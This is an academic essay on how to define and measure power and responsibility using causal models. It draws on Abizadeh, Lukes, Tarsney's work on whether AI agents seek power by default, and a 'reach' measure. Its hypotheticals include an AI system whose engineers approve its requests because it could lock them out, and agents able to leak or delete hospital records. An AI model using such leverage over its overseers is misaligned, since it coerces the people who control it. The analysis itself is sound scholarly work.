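Morriss thinks power matters to blame mainly because lacking it is a complete excuse: "if you didn't have the power, you are blameless." Having power does not, in his view, make anyone guilty. Braham and van Hees answer with the example of Firm 2, which could not have prevented the fish from dying and so would be blameless on Morriss's principle. They think this is wrong, because the firm's toxin was causally connected to the deaths, if only weakly. They deny that power is in general either necessary or sufficient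 for responsibility.

The dispute depends on which ability Firm 2 needed in order to be blameworthy. It could not have saved the fish, given what Firm 1 did, but it could have kept its own toxin out of the river. *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* argues that people are responsible for what they did only if they were at some point able to act otherwise, which requires only the second kind of ability. In its argument, someone who ought to do X is choosing between X and Y and asks which they ought to do. The right answer is "You ought to do X", which can be right only if they are able to do X. Firm 2 was able to act otherwise, so we can still blame it under this principle.

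Some philosophers reject even this weaker requirement. They use examples like Harry Frankfurt's, in which a hidden device would have forced a man to act as he did if he had not chosen to. The device never operates, and the man seems blameworthy although he could not have acted otherwise.

Abizadeh accepts that an agent who could not have changed the outcome alone may have an excuse, and that it may make no sense to demand that such an agent prevent similar outcomes in future. But he sees no reason to exempt the agent from blame altogether. That seems right for Firm 2. An inquiry that applied his view would need to know what each firm could have done, and the shares of 4/5 and 1/5 do not show this.

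Lukes reasons in the other direction, from responsibility to power. His example in Hayward and Lukes is the lack of decent, affordable housing for poor and racially oppressed people in older American cities. He calls officials who could have made a difference but did nothing "powerful because responsible". Clarissa Hayward replies that some of the disadvantage comes from the uncoordinated choices of renters, buyers, lenders and planners, none of whom could have controlled the outcome. She would still speak of power in such cases, because the constraints are social in origin and people can often change them. A causal model can include the rules of the housing market as causes of the disadvantage, but it cannot determine whether to call their effect power when no agent controls them.

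### Obedience without a command

Other people may also respond to an agent's power before the agent does anything. Abizadeh imagines a mafia boss whose henchmen kill a police officer because they correctly guess that he would want it. The boss has said nothing and does not know that the officer was a threat. No action of his caused the killing, but a causal model can include his wishes. Let W be 1 if his wishes favor the killing and H be 1 if the henchmen carry it out, with H = W. Setting W to 0 would have saved the officer, so the boss's wishes are a but-for cause of the death.

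The henchmen may obey because they fear the boss will take revenge if they fail him, an example of what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions. Or the boss may be unable to punish anyone, but his men need a leader to coordinate around because rival gangs would destroy them if he fell. Or he may be old and bedridden, with no rivals left, and his men serve him out of habit.

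An AI system could gain obedience through fear of what it might do. Suppose that one manages a company's user accounts, and the engineers approve all its requests because it could lock them out. It has never locked anyone out or threatened to. Let C be 1 if the system can lock accounts, K be 1 if the engineers believe that it can, and Y be 1 if they approve its requests:

K = C

Y = K

Setting C to 0 makes Y equal 0, so the capability is a but-for cause of the approvals even though the system has never used it. This is a good reason to think that unused power can have effects. But the equations assume that the engineers know what the system can do. If the company secretly removed the capability, K would stay at 1 and the approvals would continue. Abizadeh makes the same point about the boss, who needs only a reputation for being able and willing to take revenge.

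The reply does not cover the administrator agent. Nobody deferred to that agent because of its access, and nothing that happened depended on P being 1. The access caused nothing, although it gave the agent the power to leak the records.

Abizadeh argues that people can even exercise power over an outcome without causing it. A farmer who needs rain has a machine that can produce it, and decides to switch it on only if no rain comes naturally. It rains, so she leaves the machine off. She did not cause the rain, but she had made sure there would be some. If the model includes a variable for whether the machine runs, her readiness to use it is not a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, for the same reason that Billy's throw did not break the bottle. She could have caused rain on a dry day, but that describes her ability rather than her part in today's rain.

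A more doubtful example is the owner of a small business who wants low taxes but cannot move away. The government keeps taxes low because hundreds of similar owners would leave if it raised them. If these businesses came to depend on well-educated workers, all the owners, including this one, would want higher taxes to fund better schools, and the government would raise taxes. Abizadeh concludes that this owner has power because the tax rate varies with what he wants, even though his wishes cause nothing.

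But if we change only his wishes, the tax rate stays the same. The rate varies with his wishes only if we also change the conditions that shaped every owner's wishes, which is the kind of backtracking that Ingham and Kolodny rejected. Keith Dowding would call the owner "systematically lucky". Lukes and Haglund object that talk of luck hides how business owners constrain governments simply by pursuing their normal business. Their objection is fair for business owners as a group, since enough of them could leave, but it does not show that the one who cannot leave has power too.

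### The range of outcomes within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power without reference to a record of what an agent has done. He wanted to find out whether we should expect AI agents to seek power when we know nothing about their goals. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, which gives a probability distribution over the final outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of these distributions.

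If Ana and Ben each vote yes half the time, independently of each other, the AI system on the release board can make the probability of a release 1/4 by voting no, 3/4 by voting yes, or anything in between by randomizing its vote. This range has length 1/2, which is also the result of Dahl's subtraction.

Information can widen the range. Suppose half of all versions are faulty, and Ana and Ben cannot tell which. If the AI system cannot tell either, the board makes the right decision with probability 1/2 however the system votes. If the system can find out before voting, it can raise this probability to 3/4 by voting yes only for sound versions, or lower it to 1/4 by voting yes only for faulty ones. The system then has more power in Tarsney's sense, although its vote has the same weight as before.

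Tarsney considers four precise definitions of "a wider range". The table lists them with his results for an agent that must choose between two positions, X and Y, and whose goals we treat as random because we know nothing about them.

| Version | X gives more power than Y if | An agent with random goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every distribution that Y offers, and others too | is more likely to choose X |
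| Interiority | all of Y's distributions lie strictly inside X's range | is almost certain to choose X |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes | is more likely to choose X |

Relabeling lets us compare agents that control different things. If one person can choose between tea and coffee, and another can choose among milk, juice and water, neither can do everything the other can. But if we ignore which drinks are available, the person with three options has more power.

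Many positions remain unranked under all four versions, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could reliably predict what an agent with unknown goals would choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent with a veto can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. An agent with a boost can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

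If three of the outcomes are good and one is bad, the veto guarantees a good outcome, while the boost gives a probability of 5/6. If only one outcome is good, the veto gives it a probability of 1/3 and the boost 1/2. So which agent has more power depends on what the power is for. One natural measure takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give to that set, and averages these probabilities. It gives the veto and the boost the same score, about 0.65.

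Several agents can also each have absolute power, in this sense, over the same outcome, so power is not a fixed amount that they divide. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the order because each could bring about any outcome with certainty, and shares that add up to 1 could not represent this.

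### From past responsibility to future power

We can also build a forward-looking measure from responsibility by considering every action an agent could take. One way is to find the action with the highest expected degree of responsibility for an outcome. But this measure can be too high. If Firm 1 were certain to dump both its toxins, Firm 2 could not change the outcome, yet Chockler and Halpern's formula would still give it a score of 1/2 for dumping T2, because leaving out T1 is the only change needed to make dumping T2 critical.

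Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness, which compares the probability of an outcome under two actions, is a better starting point. If we leave out the costs and compare every pair of actions, the largest difference measures what we can call the agent's reach:

reach over outcome O = the highest value of Pr(O if the agent does a) − Pr(O if the agent does a′),

where a and a′ can be any actions open to the agent. Reach is the length of the range of probabilities that the agent can give to O. For a member of a voting body it equals Penrose–Banzhaf power when all patterns of votes are equally likely.

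The table compares reach with Braham and van Hees's shares, assuming that the other agents' options are all equally likely and that each officer can order the execution, forbid it or stay silent.

| Agent and outcome | Share in what happened | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officer, execution | 1/2 | 1 |
| Junior officer, execution | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Firm 1, death of the fish | 4/5 | 1 |
| Firm 2, death of the fish | 1/5 | 1/4 |
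| Voter with an unneeded vote, harmful proposal | 0 | 3/16 |
| Administrator agent, leak | no leak occurred | 1 |
| Restricted agent, leak | no leak occurred | 0 |

Reach differs between the two officers, and it includes power that the administrator agent has never used. If we know more about the other agents, we should use that knowledge when we calculate reach. The junior officer's reach rises to 1 if his superior is certain to stay silent, and Firm 2's falls to 0 if Firm 1 is certain to dump both toxins. To cover the mafia boss who gives no orders, we would also have to vary what he wants.

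### Defining power or doing without it

Reach uses only probabilities of what would happen if we intervened on an agent's actions, so it supports the translation of "has power to" into "can cause" that Braham (2008) analyzed. But the formula compares the actions open to the agent, meaning those it can perform. We could try to remove this second "can" by counting an action as open to an agent when the agent would perform it if it decided to. That works for the administrator agent's command to copy the records, which the network would carry out.

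It works less well for Bob and the bomb with the 100-digit code. If he had decided to press the right keys in the right order, he would have pressed them, but he did not know which keys were right. We can exclude this option by allowing only strategies that an agent could identify from what it knows, as Baier and colleagues do. Bob then has no reach over the explosion unless he knows the code or makes a very lucky guess.

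Suppose the administrator agent's developer has trained it to refuse to copy customer records, and it always refuses. If we count only the actions it might actually choose, its reach over a leak is 0. This resembles Hobbes's view that a king who never dissolves parliament could never have dissolved it. If we count everything its access permits, its reach is 1. A company deciding what access to give the agent should use 1, because it needs to consider what would happen if the training failed. To estimate how likely a leak is, the company should also consider how reliably the agent refuses.

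We can make all these choices in causal terms, but they are choices about what counts as an ability. Reach therefore defines power causally without eliminating it, just as a causal definition of poison doesn't eliminate the concept of poison. Someone who stopped using the word "power" would still have to list what an agent could do and calculate the same number. Eliminating the concept would require showing that nobody needs such a number, but Morriss's practical and evaluative purposes both seem to require one.

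Another argument for elimination concerns explanation. In *The role of power in social explanation*, Menge argues that power can be central to explaining social events only if a general theory identifies a stable causal capacity, one that has its characteristic effect under many different social conditions. Menge examines theories that base power on the ability to use force, on access to resources or on collective acceptance, and concludes that none identifies such a capacity.

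The AI system that manages user accounts supports this argument. Its power over the engineers would disappear if they learned that the company could restore a locked account within a minute. Saying that they approved its requests because it was powerful would explain little. The threat of being locked out and their belief in it would be a better explanation. But the company can still ask how much the system could do under present conditions, and the answer would be useful even if it changed next month.

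### Combined outcomes and stakes

Reach, like the measures of responsibility behind it, is measured for one outcome at a time, so it can miss which outcomes an agent could bring about together. Suppose two AI agents maintain the only three copies of a hospital's records. The first agent can delete any one copy before its access expires, while the second can delete any number. Each has a reach of 1 over the loss of each copy, but only the second could destroy all the records.

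We could treat the loss of all three copies as a separate outcome, over which the limited agent has a reach of 0 and the unlimited agent has a reach of 1. But three copies can survive or disappear in 8 combinations, and 20 copies in more than a million, so somebody has to decide in advance which combinations to check. Tarsney's definition avoids this problem because it compares distributions over complete outcomes. The unlimited agent can do everything the limited agent can and more, so it has more power under inclusion.

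Reach also doesn't measure how much is at stake. An agent that controls the color of a hospital's website and one that controls its ventilators can each have a reach of 1. For Lukes and Haglund, one person has more overall power than another if the first can bring about more significant outcomes. They think the most natural way to judge an outcome's significance is by how it affects people's interests, which requires value judgments.

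The hospital could make its own judgment by assigning a loss to each complete outcome o and asking for the worst that an agent could do:

largest expected loss = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ Pr(o if the agent does a) × loss(o).

Suppose that losing one copy costs the hospital $1,000, losing two costs $2,000, and losing all three costs $10 million. The limited agent could then cause a loss of $1,000 and the unlimited agent a loss of $10 million. The figures depend on whose losses we count, and a patient might value the records more than the hospital's accountant would. The formula also leaves out the power to do good. An agent that could only restore deleted copies would score 0, although the hospital might depend on it completely after an accidental deletion.
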